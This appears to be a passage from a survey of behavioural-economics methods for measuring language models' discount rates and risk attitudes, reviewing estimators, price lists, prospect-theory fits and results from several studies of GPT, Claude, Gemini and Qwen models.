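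The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation in these scores, and the names had no significant effect overall. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was slightly less patient for users with typically female names, at 13.0% against 12.3% for typically male ones. The 97.9% is unsurprising given how far apart the models were, with one at around 12% and five between about 3% and 6%. Adding a name is also a very mild change, so the test shows that one irrelevant sentence has little effect, but not what would happen if the experimenter rewrote the question.

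### Maximum likelihood with a noise parameter

Goli and Singh's study dates from 2023, and its models are now of historical interest, but the estimator is still useful. It starts from the present value of each option, V = x/(1+r)^t, where x is the amount and t the delay in years. (They write δ for the discount rate r.) The probability of choosing the sooner option is then

P(sooner) = V_sooner^(1/μ) / (V_sooner^(1/μ) + V_later^(1/μ))

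The noise parameter μ sets how closely choices follow present value. When μ is near zero, the chooser always takes the option with the higher present value. When μ is very large, the chooser takes each option about half the time, whatever the options are worth.

The sooner option was always 1,000 tokens in one month. The later option came between 1 and 36 months after that, and Goli and Singh set its size by adding interest at a yearly rate i, which ranged from 5% to 200%. Nine delays and seven interest rates make 63 combinations, or cells. With this design, the formula simplifies to

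log-odds of sooner = (D/μ) × [ln(1+r) − ln(1+i)]

where D is the time between the two payments in years. The log-odds are zero, and the choice is even, exactly when the offered rate i equals the discount rate r. The estimator is therefore looking for the interest rate at which the model would choose each option equally often.

Suppose a model takes the sooner payment 80% of the time when waiting one more year earns 50%, and 60% of the time when it earns 100%. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41. Putting both into the formula gives two equations in μ and r, and solving them gives μ = 0.29 and r = 125%. Neither offer was as high as 125%, so the estimate assumes that the trend between the two offers continues beyond them.

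With 63 cells, no pair of values for r and μ will fit every share exactly, so the computer searches for the pair that makes the observed answers most probable. This method, maximum likelihood estimation, maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of all the choices made. Unlike the best-fitting step, it can work with a few widely spaced offers, and it gives a standard margin of error. But it relies on the formula being roughly right. For example, the formula treats 2,000 tokens as exactly twice as valuable as 1,000. If extra money is worth less and less to the chooser, the estimate of r will be too high.

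When the data are dense, the two methods give nearly the same estimate. For the invented one-year answers above, maximum likelihood gives an r of about 7.0%, and the best-fitting step gives 7.2%.

### What Goli and Singh found

Goli and Singh tested the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 in 22 languages. In each language, they collected 100 answers per cell from GPT-3.5 and 10 from GPT-4, which was much more expensive.

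GPT-3.5 chose the later payment 22% of the time on average, and this share barely changed as the interest rate rose from 5% to 200%. When both payments came on the same date, it picked the larger one 74% of the time. Goli and Singh describe this as a lexicographic preference, in which the amount matters only if the dates are equal. No discount rate can describe such a preference, so they did not estimate one.

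The same check is worth making on newer models. In 2026 tests, Tak and colleagues estimated how the probability of waiting varied with the length of the delay and the size of the premium. For most of their models, including several that reasoned before answering, the estimates lacked the orderly pattern that discounting implies. One can still fit a discount rate to such answers, but it would mean very little.

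GPT-4 did respond to the interest rate, but it was extremely impatient. It waited in only 16% of its choices, and its estimated r was above 100% in every language. When prompted to think step by step and explain its decision first, it waited 34.5% of the time and its r fell, but stayed above 100% in many languages.

Goli and Singh used the languages to test whether GPT-4 would reproduce a pattern found in people. Earlier research had found that speakers of languages with a weak future tense, such as German and Mandarin, save and plan ahead more. German speakers can use the present tense for a trip to the cinema tomorrow, while English usually needs "will" or "going to". Goli and Singh pooled ten weak-future languages and twelve strong-future ones. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals for r.

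| GPT-4 prompt | Weak future tense | Strong future tense |
|---|---|---|
| Choice only | 172% to 195% | 195% to 221% |
| Reasons first | 121% to 137% | 130% to 147% |

GPT-4 was more patient in the weak-future languages under both prompts, as research on people would predict. When it gave reasons, however, the intervals overlapped, so the difference could be due to chance. The languages also differ in much besides grammar, including how much text in each the model probably learned from. Their ranking changed considerably between models and prompts, which would be odd if grammar were the main cause. In the version published in *Marketing Science*, Goli and Singh (2024) warn that preferences taken directly from a model's answers may be misleading, and recommend using its explanations to generate hypotheses to test on people.

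### Why the two studies disagree

GPT-4 chose to wait a year only if its money would more than double, while most of the models that Fish and colleagues tested would wait for a return of 4% to 8%. The choice of estimator can't explain a gap this large, since different estimators produce nearly the same discount rate from the same answers.

The use of tokens can't explain GPT-4's high discount rate. Models have no obvious way to value a token, and GPT-4's answers could have reflected a risk that tokens would lose value. But when Goli and Singh repeated the English questions in US dollars and the Danish ones in kroner, r was still 119% for dollars and 129% for kroner. Human studies had found rates of 4% to 30% for dollars and 25% to 28% for kroner.

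Fish and colleagues always asked for reasoning first, which made GPT-4 more patient too, but not nearly enough to explain the difference between the two studies' discount rates. The difference in payment timing would probably have the opposite effect. Goli and Singh delayed the sooner payment by a month so that present bias would not affect the choice. Fish and colleagues offered the $100 immediately, which should make a present-biased chooser look less patient, yet their rates are far lower than Goli and Singh's.

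The remaining explanations are the difference in models and the role that the prompt gave them. Goli and Singh told GPT-4 that it was a survey participant, which invites it to imitate a person, and people are often impatient. Fish and colleagues asked for a choice on a user's behalf, which is closer to a request for financial advice. Neither team ran one model under both prompts, so their results can't separate the two explanations. The difference in models probably matters more, because Ross, Kim and Lo used different prompts in 2024 and also found that GPT-4 discounted delayed money more steeply than people do.

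The studies also offered very different rates. At one year, the highest offer from Fish and colleagues was $120, a return of 20%, while Goli and Singh offered returns of up to 200%. Fish and colleagues' design therefore could not have measured GPT-4's impatience. The difference in offers does not explain the low rates of the newer models, which accepted returns of around 6% even though higher returns were available.

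### When the answer lies outside the offers

A chooser with an r of 119% would want $219 in a year to give up $100 now. It would refuse every offer in the one-year questions that Fish and colleagues used, so all rates high enough to put the step above $120 would fit its choices perfectly. The researchers break ties by taking the median, so a search that ends at 20% would report about 19%, with a reliability of 1. A search that ends at 30% would report about 24%. Either figure would show only that the chooser wanted more than $120.

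Combining the four delays helps a little. A model that refused everything would get the maximum rate of 20%, with a reliability of 0.75, and a score at the end of the search range should make a reader suspicious. None of the 16 combined scores is near it. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's one-month rate of 24.8% is above the stated limit, so the search for single delays evidently went higher than described. The 24.8% is still a genuine estimate, because the one-month offers went up to a continuously compounded rate of 58%.

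Maximum likelihood has a different weakness. It can produce a precise-looking estimate outside the range of rates offered. The confidence interval for GPT-4 in strong-future languages runs from 195% to 221%, but the highest rate offered was 200%, so the part of the interval above that depends entirely on the assumed formula. The lowest rate Goli and Singh offered was 5%, so a model like GPT-5 mini would have accepted nearly every offer, and their design could have shown little more than that its rate was low.

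*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* found that two small Qwen3 models looked much more patient than people on a standard questionnaire with 27 fixed choices. To search more widely, the researchers kept the sooner sum and delay from each question and raised the later sum to as much as 20 times the sooner one, looking for the point where the model switched. When Qwen3-4B explained its reasoning before choosing, they found a switching point for only 10 of the 27 questions. In one case, the model took $31 today over a guaranteed $620 in a week.

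Averages can hide this kind of refusal. Without reasoning, the same model had a switching point on 26 of the 27 questions, and the mean value of k, the steepness of a hyperbolic discount curve, was 0.076 per day. With reasoning, the mean fell to 0.043, but it covered only the ten questions on which the model switched. It excluded the questions on which the model turned down 20 times the money, so the lower mean doesn't show that the model became more patient.

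The problem also appears in estimates of a related quantity, the price of waiting an hour. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models whether a user in each of 193 countries should accept amounts from $1 to $25 for a 60-minute delay to an appointment. It estimated the amount at which each model's answer changed from no to yes, and set estimates outside that range to the nearer limit. Under one of three wordings, Mistral Large 3's estimate was $25 for every country. Because $25 here means $25 or more, any differences the model made between countries are lost. GLM-5.2 averaged $1.10 for African countries, almost the minimum.

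When queries are cheap, an experimenter can keep raising or lowering the offer until the model switches between the sooner and later options. If it never switches, the experimenter can report a limit on the discount rate, such as "above 200%". Reporting how often the model chose the later option at the lowest and highest offers also lets readers see whether the range was wide enough. Widening the range carries less risk with models than with people. A person who sees a whole price list may be drawn to the middle of it, but a model that gets each question in a separate session sees only one offer.

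### Patience or the market rate

Even a well-measured rate may not reflect patience, given Ramsey's point that anyone who can save and borrow should follow the market rate. In practice, savers and borrowers face different rates. Suppose a savings account pays 4%, a bank lends at 8%, and someone must choose between $100 today and a larger sum in a year. However patient they are, they should refuse $103, because $100 in the account would grow to $104. They should accept $110 even if they are impatient, because they can borrow $100 today, repay $108 and keep $2. Their patience should affect the choice only for offers between $104 and $108.

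Most of the 16 models have rates of about this size, so their scores may reflect what they have learned about interest rates. GPT-5 fits this explanation best. Its continuously compounded rates at the four delays were 5.4%, 5.2%, 4.7% and 4.9%, each with a reliability of at least 0.97. A chooser who applied a 5% market rate would produce almost the same results.

The explanation works less well for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In one of 20 repeats, it chose $100 now over $105 in a month, turning down a return of about 80% a year, which no savings account pays. Its written reasoning described the return as very high but listed the value of having cash available, the risk of default and the trouble of keeping track of a future payment for $5. These reasons aren't signs of impatience in the usual sense either. A fixed $1 cost of waiting would add about 12 percentage points to the yearly rate at one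 month, but less than 0.2 points at five years.

A model's written reasons for its choices are poor evidence of its discount rate. Goli and Singh found that GPT-4's explanations often discussed investment and opportunity cost, as an economist's would, yet its choices implied discount rates above 100%. As the offered interest rose, the explanations mentioned opportunity cost less often and urgent needs more often. The model may have been giving whichever argument could still justify taking the money early, though the averages also include explanations for choosing to wait.

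The small Qwen3 models' stated reasons match their choices less closely. Qwen3-4B chose $31 today over $85 in a week, and its explanation mentioned inflation. When it was prompted to answer as a heroin user, its arguments for taking $47 now were nearly identical whether the later sum was $924 or $925, but it chose the $47 over $924 and the $925 over $47.

A third possibility is that a model takes its discount rate from published research. Mazyaki and colleagues show an exchange in which a model, when asked how it arrived at its switching point, replied that it had no preferences of its own and had used a rate commonly observed in experiments on people. A model's account of its own workings deserves caution too, but this one is plausible because the training data presumably include many papers about such experiments. If it is right, a rate that matches human data might show only that the model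 has learned the published results.

A better test would vary the market rate in the prompt, for example by saying that savings accounts pay 2% in one version and 9% in another. If the model's switching point moved with the stated rate, the original 5% probably reflected financial knowledge. If it stayed at 5%, the model would have a default that doesn't depend on the market. Neither Fish and colleagues nor Goli and Singh tried this. The competency test comes close, but its prompt includes the rate the user wants applied, so a correct answer shows only that the model can follow the instruction.

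Another approach is to ask about something that nobody can deposit or borrow, such as an hour of waiting, so that no interest rate applies. He and colleagues asked a question of this kind, but two of their models still seem to have relied on a market price. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, national mean income explained more than 80% of the variation between countries, as if the models were paying users for lost wages. Patience scores from human surveys explained less than 30%. The pattern was much weaker in the other three models, and income explained only about a quarter of the variation for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large 3.

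## Testing the shape of the discount curve

In tests by Fish and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's yearly discount rate fell from 24.8% for a one-month delay to 12.0% for a one-year delay, so no single rate describes its choices. A hyperbolic chooser's rate also falls with delay, but from 24.8% at one month it would fall only to about 22% at one year, so a hyperbolic curve doesn't fit this model either. An experimenter needs indifference points at several delays to find out which curve, if any, describes a model's choices.

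### Fitting and comparing curves

Suppose a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $1,200 in a year. An exponential curve with r = 20% per year and a hyperbolic curve with k = 0.2 per year fit that single point equally well, but they predict different indifference points at other delays.

| Delay | Hyperbolic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $1,017 | $1,015 |
| 6 months | $1,100 | $1,095 |
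| 1 year | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| 2 years | $1,400 | $1,440 |
| 5 years | $2,000 | $2,488 |

The hyperbolic chooser requires another $200 for each year of waiting, while the exponential chooser requires 20% more each year, compounded. The two predictions differ by at most $5 during the first year, a gap that ordinary choice noise can easily hide, but by $488 at five years.

The gap between the two predictions is smaller for patient choosers. If the one-year amount were $1,050, the hyperbolic curve would predict $1,250 at five years and $2,000 at twenty, while the exponential curve would predict $1,276 and $2,653. Most of the models that Fish and colleagues tested have rates near 5%, so an experimenter would need very long delays to tell which shape their curves have.

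To compare the curves on real answers, researchers divide the sooner amount by the indifference amount at each delay, which gives today's value of one delayed dollar. For example, an indifference point of $1,440 at two years gives 0.69. They then find the r and k that bring the exponential and hyperbolic curves, respectively, closest to all the points. The curve with the smaller remaining error fits better, and the comparison is fair because each curve has one adjustable number. The quasi-hyperbolic curve has two, β and r. It becomes the exponential when β is 1, so it can never fit worse than the exponential, and a slightly better fit is no evidence for it.

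### Moving both dates back

Choices between money now and money later cannot establish present bias, however well a hyperbolic curve fits them. Because the sooner payment is always immediate, a later payment date also means a longer wait, and the choices don't show which of the two lowers the discount rate. For example, a chooser might require 20% simple interest per year on any wait, whenever the wait begins. In place of $1,000 today, it would require $1,200, $1,400 and $2,000 after one, two and five years, which are the amounts in the hyperbolic column above. But it would also require 20% to wait from year ten to year eleven, so it would never reverse a choice when both dates move by the same amount.

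The experimenter therefore needs a second pair with the same amounts and the same gap between the dates, but a later start. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses this design. The first question offers a smaller reward now or a larger one after a delay, and the second adds a much longer wait before both. The model answers on a seven-point scale. A case counts as hyperbolic discounting if the model leans towards the smaller reward in the first question and the larger one in the second.

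Noise can also make a model switch from "now" to "later". If there are only two possible answers, a model that picks at random will make this switch a quarter of the time and the opposite switch equally often. Switches from "now" to "later" are therefore evidence of present bias only if they outnumber switches in the other direction.

Most of the experiments on models lack the necessary pairs. Goli and Singh always put the sooner payment one month away, and the two curve-fitting studies below always make it immediate. Tak and colleagues included suitable pairs, with two-week waits that began today, in two weeks and in four weeks. But the equation they fitted uses only the length of the wait, so it treats all three alike. Separating the answers by start date would directly test for present bias.

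A positive result, like a human-like discount rate, could still reflect published research in the model's training data. In the exchange that Mazyaki and colleagues reproduce, the DeepSeek model's output also described people as impatient in the short term but more patient when both options lie in the future.

### Hyperbolic fits for GPT-4 and GPT-4o

Ross and colleagues gave nine models from 2023 and early 2024 a "waiting game", in which they chose between $1,000 in one month to fifty years and an amount between $0 and $1,000 now, such as $1,000 in one month or $920 now. The game had 217 settings, and the researchers collected 100 answers to each at a temperature of 1. Because the later sum was fixed, each indifference point was an immediate amount.

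Each model had to pass a competence test before a curve was fitted. It had to value the $1,000 less as the delay grew, and to prefer some money to none at any delay. Six of the nine models failed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and the two larger Llama 2 models sometimes chose $0 now over money later. The smallest Llama 2 model and Mistral 7B did not value the $1,000 steadily less as the delay grew. Only GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro passed, and all three discounted more steeply than the people in the 1991 experiment that supplied the design.

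The hyperbolic curve accounted for 99% of the variation in GPT-4's indifference points and 97% for GPT-4 Turbo, but only 57% for Gemini. Gemini's value of k is therefore a poor summary of its choices. The two high figures are weaker evidence for a hyperbola than they look, because Ross and colleagues report no exponential fit for comparison. If a perfectly exponential chooser with r at 20% were measured at delays of one month, six months, and 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 years, the best hyperbolic curve would still account for about 97% of the variation in its answers.

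Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted both exponential and hyperbolic discount curves to models' choices. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months, answering only "A" or "B". For each delay, they used a logistic (S-shaped) curve of the probability of waiting against the later sum to estimate the indifference point, the sum at which a model was equally likely to choose either option. GPT-4o's indifference points followed a hyperbola closely and an exponential poorly. As model size increased, the hyperbolic fit improved and the exponential fit got worse.

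Mazeika and colleagues excluded models without consistent discount curves from their main analysis. This is reasonable, since comparing the fit of two curves is not useful when a model's answers follow neither. But the finding may therefore apply only to models that already discount in an orderly way, and these were a minority in the waiting game.

The better hyperbolic fit suggests that GPT-4o's yearly rate fell as the delay grew. Mazeika and colleagues also conclude that larger models put considerable weight on the future, but this doesn't follow from the fit, because a hyperbolic curve can be steep or shallow. $1,000 in five years is worth $38 today on a hyperbolic curve with k at 5 per year, compared with $784 on an exponential curve with r at 5%.

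The fit also does not show why the rate fell. The hyperbolic formula is the same as simple interest, so a model that calculates a fair return without compounding will look hyperbolic. This explanation is plausible because GPT-4o had to answer with a single letter and could not write out a compound-interest calculation. Repeating the experiment with reasoning allowed would be an easy way to test it.

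Comparing only two curves can also favor one when neither is right. For example, if an experimenter measured the quasi-hyperbolic chooser with β at 0.7 and r at 4.5% at delays of one month, one year and five years, the best-fitting hyperbola would come closer to its answers than the best-fitting exponential, although both would miss the one-month point badly.

### Choices that no discount curve fits

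Tak and colleagues kept the disorderly models in their analysis. Their questions offered sums between $6 and $85, with waits of one week to six months. They then fitted this equation to the answers:

log-odds of waiting = b₀ + b₁ × (length of wait) + b₂ × (premium for waiting)

Under any discount curve with a positive rate, b₁ must be negative and b₂ positive, so that a longer wait requires a larger premium. Most models did not show this pattern. For Qwen3-4B with reasoning, the fitted equation implied a smaller premium for a longer wait. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, whose premiums rose with the delay both with and without reasoning, though the indifference points differed noticeably between the two versions.

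The offers may explain part of the disorder. In one set of questions, the smallest premium was 17%, for a wait of at most six weeks. A model that discounts at 5% a year needs a premium of only about 0.6% to wait six weeks, so it would always wait, and the length of the wait would have no visible effect on its choices. This can't be the whole explanation for Qwen3-4B, because its fitted equation has a line of indifference, which slopes the wrong way.

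*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* gives another reason to doubt that Qwen3-4B has a stable discount curve. If a hyperbola described its choices, every question would give the same k. The model's k was 0.0025 per day on the standard questionnaire, but the 26 switching points it produced without reasoning gave a median k of 0.018 and a maximum of 0.657. These three rates make $100 in 30 days worth $93, $65 and $5 today. People's rates also vary with the size of the payment, usually falling as it grows, but one curve seems unlikely to cover a range this wide.

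### Deadlines and current models

The same paper also tested 30 models, including several from 2026, on a different kind of time question. Each model answered 960 prompts that offered either $20,000 in six months or between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts also gave a time horizon for the decision. If the horizon is one, two or five years, only the $20,000 can arrive in time, so it is the right choice at any discount rate. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year payment.

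| Model | 2-year horizon | 10-year horizon | 50-year horizon | No horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | 82% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 100% | 82% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 100% | 97% | 94% |

The 50% result for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 is due entirely to position bias. At the two-year horizon, its choice changed every time the researchers swapped the order of the options. Most of the small open models failed at horizons of one to five years, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models were right at least 95% of the time.

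The paper attributes the Claude models' success to a crude rule, "under ten years means short-term", rather than to reasoning about which payments can arrive in time. For Opus 4.7, the data fit both explanations, because the larger payment comes in exactly ten years and a model that reasoned perfectly would also switch at ten years. The argument is stronger for the smaller Claude models, whose choices began to depend on the order of the options at horizons of 20 and 50 years. Moving the larger payment to, say, seven years would show which explanation is right.

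The prompts without a horizon come closer to measuring patience. GPT-5.4 chose the ten-year payment 62.5% of the time when it was $100,000 and every time when it was $300,000 or more. The $20,000 would have to grow by about 18% a year to reach $100,000 over the extra nine and a half years, so the model was probably indifferent at a rate slightly below that. Fish and colleagues found much lower rates, 4% to 8%, for most models from 2024 and 2025. The comparison is rough because a payment due in ten years also carries more risk of default.

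Order mattered far more for two of the Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year payment 94% of the time when it came second in the list and 17% when it came first. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 100% and 23%. An experimenter who used only one order would have called both models very patient or very impatient, depending on which one.

### Changing a model's time orientation

The simplest way to make a model more patient is to instruct it to be patient. Mazyaki and colleagues gave 12 models from 2024 and 2025 a price list with eight rows. Each row offered a choice between 20 cents in four weeks and a sum in one week, which started at 20 cents and fell by a cent per row to 13 cents. The model had to name the first row where it would choose to wait for the later payment. The researchers told the model that it needed to be future-oriented in one version of the prompt and present-oriented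 in another.

The researchers converted each answer into a discount factor for the three-week gap, from 0.62 for the least patient answer to 0.95 for the most patient. They then subtracted the average under the present-oriented prompt from the average under the future-oriented one. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini came close to the largest possible difference, 0.33. Both chose later payments when told they were a finance minister and earlier ones when told to imagine a national disaster. Grok-3 and Gemma 3 gave the same answer in every trial.

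GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Its answers were also widely scattered, although Mazeika and colleagues had found a smooth hyperbolic curve for the same model. The two tasks differ a lot, since the model gives a row number in one and chooses between two sums in the other, but a stable discount curve should be the same in both.

This list is much too coarse to measure ordinary patience. Giving up 19 cents for 20 cents three weeks later earns 5.3%, which compounds to more than 140% a year, so choosers with r at 5% and at 100% would both switch at the second row. The list also cannot show the shape of the discount curve, because it has only one pair of dates. A large shift in the model's choices on this list is evidence that it follows an instruction about time, but not that it would follow the instruction sensibly when advising someone on savings.

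Personas have less predictable effects than direct instructions. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* asked two Qwen3 models to answer the 27-question survey as a heroin user. Without reasoning, k rose about 1.6-fold in both models. In the human study used for comparison, heroin patients had a k about twice that of the control group. With reasoning, however, Qwen3-8B chose the later payment on 22 of the 27 questions and explained that waiting would help its recovery. It even chose $54 in 117 days over $54 at once, which no positive discount rate can explain.

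The same team also found a direction in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's internal activity that separates short-term from long-term content, and added it to the activity while the model was answering. At the best setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, enough to turn an even choice into a 77% preference. Subtracting the direction pushed the model's free-form writing towards urgent, short-term fixes. Stronger interventions made the text worse.

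The intervention could increase the share of long-term answers without lowering the discount rate, by making the model favour the later option whatever the amounts and dates. That would raise b₀ in the equation above. If the intervention instead made the length of the wait matter less, b₁ would move towards zero. Only this second effect would be a change in how the model discounts delay, and the team could look for it by repeating the sooner-or-later questions at several delays with the intervention on.

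## Measuring risk attitude with price lists and sure amounts

*Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) presented a price list that became the standard laboratory test of risk attitude. Each of its ten rows offers a choice between two lotteries. The safe one pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of winning the higher prize is the same for both lotteries and rises from 10% in row 1 to 100% in row 10. Most people start with the safe lottery and switch to the risky one partway down, with more risk-averse people switching later.

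### From a switching row to a coefficient

A risk-neutral chooser compares expected values. A chooser with square-root utility, for whom the risk-aversion coefficient γ is 0.5, compares probability-weighted averages of the square roots. In row 6, for example, the safe lottery scores 0.6 × √2.00 + 0.4 × √1.60 = 1.354. These two choosers switch in different places:

| Row | Chance of higher prize | Expected value, safe | Expected value, risky | Average square root, safe | Average square root, risky |
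|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | 1.325 | 0.975 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | 1.340 | 1.139 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | 1.354 | 1.304 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | 1.369 | 1.468 |

The risk-neutral chooser takes the safe lottery in the first four rows and then switches to the risky one, while the square-root chooser switches after six rows.

Each of these rows has a value of γ at which its two lotteries are equally good. This value is 0.41 for row 6 and 0.68 for row 7, so someone who makes six safe choices has a γ between 0.41 and 0.68. Holt and Laury worked out the interval for each number of safe choices and gave the list to 212 people, mostly students. Some also faced prizes 20 times as large, either imaginary or paid in cash.

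| Safe choices | γ | Small cash prizes | 20 times larger, imaginary | 20 times larger, cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | below −0.15 | 8% | 15% | 6% |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 26% | 29% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 26% | 16% | 19% |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 13% | 9% | 22% |
| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 | 3% | 3% | 11% |
| 9 or 10 | above 1.37 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

People became more cautious with large prizes when the prizes were real, but not when they were hypothetical. Since nobody pays a language model, its answers are most like people's answers about hypothetical prizes.

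An expected utility maximiser who likes money can switch only once, from the safe lottery to the risky one. The higher prize becomes more likely in both lotteries with each row down the list, but it exceeds the lower prize by $3.75 in the risky lottery and only $0.40 in the safe one, so the risky lottery becomes relatively more attractive in every row. A switch back to the safe lottery therefore indicates choice noise or a decision rule that expected utility theory doesn't allow. In the first round, 28 of the 212 people switched back at least once. Holt and Laury still counted these people's safe choices, because the stray answers were few and usually close to a clear switching point.

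That shortcut is more likely to mislead when the subject is a model. A model that answers at random makes five safe choices on average, which would put its γ between 0.15 and 0.41 and make it look slightly risk averse. A safe choice in row 10 is a warning sign because it means taking a certain $2.00 over a certain $3.85. No attitude to risk can explain that choice, so the model may have misread the question or have a strong position bias. Holt and Laury's classification groups nine and ten safe choices together, so an experimenter who uses it with a model should report row 10 separately.

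Even with a clean switch, the coefficient is valid only if the assumed utility function is right. Suppose someone needs $1.50 for a bus fare and hardly cares about money beyond that. The safe lottery always covers the fare, so they choose it in rows 1 to 9, which implies a γ above 1.37. Yet they would swap a certain $1.40 for a small chance of $1.60, which is extreme risk seeking. *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (2023) found that this problem is common in people. The number of safe choices people made did not correlate with whether their other choices showed that each extra dollar was worth less to them.

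### One list or many sessions

An experimenter can show a model the whole list at once or put each row in its own session. A model given the whole list can check each answer against the row above, so a single switch shows the row at which its choice changes, but not how consistently it would switch there if it were given each row separately.

Repeating each row in separate sessions shows whether the share of safe choices falls sharply or gradually around the switching point. Mikaelson and colleagues used separate sessions in most of their tests so that the range of offers could not serve as a reference point. When they compared separate sessions with showing all the offers together on OpenAI's models, the early models were closer to risk neutrality when they saw the full list, just as they were when asked to explain their thinking.

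For people, the main drawback of a price list is the effort of completing it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) suggests that an AI agent could show its user a price list to learn how much risk to take on their behalf, but warns that some users would give up before finishing it.

### Certainty equivalents and prospect theory

Many studies of models keep the lottery fixed and vary a sure amount instead. The switching point is then the lottery's certainty equivalent, which is a sum of money and does not depend on any assumed utility function. To summarise the certainty equivalents of many lotteries, researchers usually fit prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 and revised in 1992. It values gains and losses separately:

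v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

An α below 1 makes each extra dollar of gain count for less, as a positive γ does. A β below 1 does the same for losses, which encourages gambling to avoid a sure loss. Loss aversion, λ, multiplies the value of every loss. The theory also replaces each probability p with a weight:

w(p) = p^φ / (p^φ + (1−p)^φ)^(1/φ)

When φ is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. The 1992 estimates for people were 0.88 for both α and β, 2.25 for λ, and a φ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

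A 10% chance of $100 has an expected value of $10. With the human estimates, the value of $100 is 100^0.88, or 57.5, and the weight of a 10% chance is 0.186, so the value of the gamble is their product, 10.7. The sure amount with that value, called the certainty equivalent, is 10.7^(1/0.88), or about $14.80, so the typical person in the 1992 experiment would rather gamble than take $12. Without the probability weighting, the certainty equivalent would be $7.30. For a 90% chance of $100, the same parameters give $68, which is below the expected value of $90.

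Fitting works in the other direction and searches for the parameters whose predicted certainty equivalents come closest to the observed ones. The lotteries must cover a wide range of probabilities, because otherwise researchers can mistake probability weighting for a dislike of risk. For example, under the 1992 theory, someone who values every dollar equally but weights probabilities as the typical person does would make five safe choices on the Holt-Laury list and look slightly risk averse.

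Estimating loss aversion requires lotteries that mix gains and losses. If every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies the values of both the lottery and the sure loss, so it cancels out of the certainty equivalent. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) points out a related problem with fitting choices directly. In lotteries with only losses, a larger λ has the same effect as less choice noise, so the two cannot be estimated separately.

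### The gambling game of 2024

Ross and colleagues adapted the 1992 experiment into a gambling game with 56 settings and collected 100 answers for each. The prompt described a lottery, stated its expected value and listed seven sure amounts, and the model accepted or rejected each one. Its answers counted as valid only if they were consistent with a single switching point. Of the nine models that also played the waiting game, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo gave valid answers more than 80% of the time, the standard for passing the competence test.

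The paper plots the fitted parameters without printing their values, but it describes how they compare with the human ones. For gains, neither model distorted probabilities, and both were less risk averse than people are. For losses, GPT-4 was risk averse, while GPT-4 Turbo was risk seeking, as people are, and distorted probabilities more than people do. The fitted functions accounted for 99% of the variation in GPT-4's certainty equivalents and 92% in GPT-4 Turbo's. The paper's introduction calls the models' risk aversion "similar" to that of people, but the results section is the better guide because it reports the fitted curves.

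The introduction also reports weaker loss aversion than in people, but this finding may be less reliable. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) notes that the estimates of λ were much less precise than those of the other parameters. It suggests that Ross and colleagues used the original 1992 lotteries, none of which mix gains and losses, although Ross and colleagues say that some of their lotteries mixed the two.

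The same paper found that GPT-4o often misjudged the size of sure losses in this kind of list. It therefore asked the model to think step by step and then directly state the smallest sure amount it would accept instead of the gamble. For nearly all of the 1992 lotteries, GPT-4o gave the expected value or an amount very close to it. Human certainty equivalents for these lotteries have been in print for decades, but the model evidently wasn't reciting them. In a second set of lotteries that did mix gains and losses, its λ and probability weighting were statistically indistinguishable from 1, the value for no loss aversion and no distortion.

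Asking for a number is efficient, but it may not give the same valuation as a series of yes-or-no questions. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) compared the two formats on a proposal that would raise taxes. When asked for the most it would pay, a Claude Haiku model gave median answers between $575 and $1,650 a year, but it accepted $3,000 every time in a yes-or-no vote. The questions involved no gambling, so the gap may differ for certainty equivalents.

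Other studies from this period, including Jia and colleagues (2024), also fitted utility functions to models' lottery choices. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) warn that many such studies interpreted the parameters without checking closely how well the function fitted. They tried a wide range of functions on six small models. The best one predicted 94% of new choices by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only 60% of those by a small DeepSeek reasoning model, where guessing would get 50%. A coefficient fitted to the DeepSeek model would therefore describe very little of its behaviour.

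### Loss aversion in small models

Two studies repeated the gambling game on small open models. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-32B. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) tested Llama3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, telling them to answer as each of 400 invented people. The last column of the table shows the prize each chooser would need before accepting a coin flip that might lose $100, calculated from the published parameters. The figures for Llama and OLMo are based on averages for male personas.

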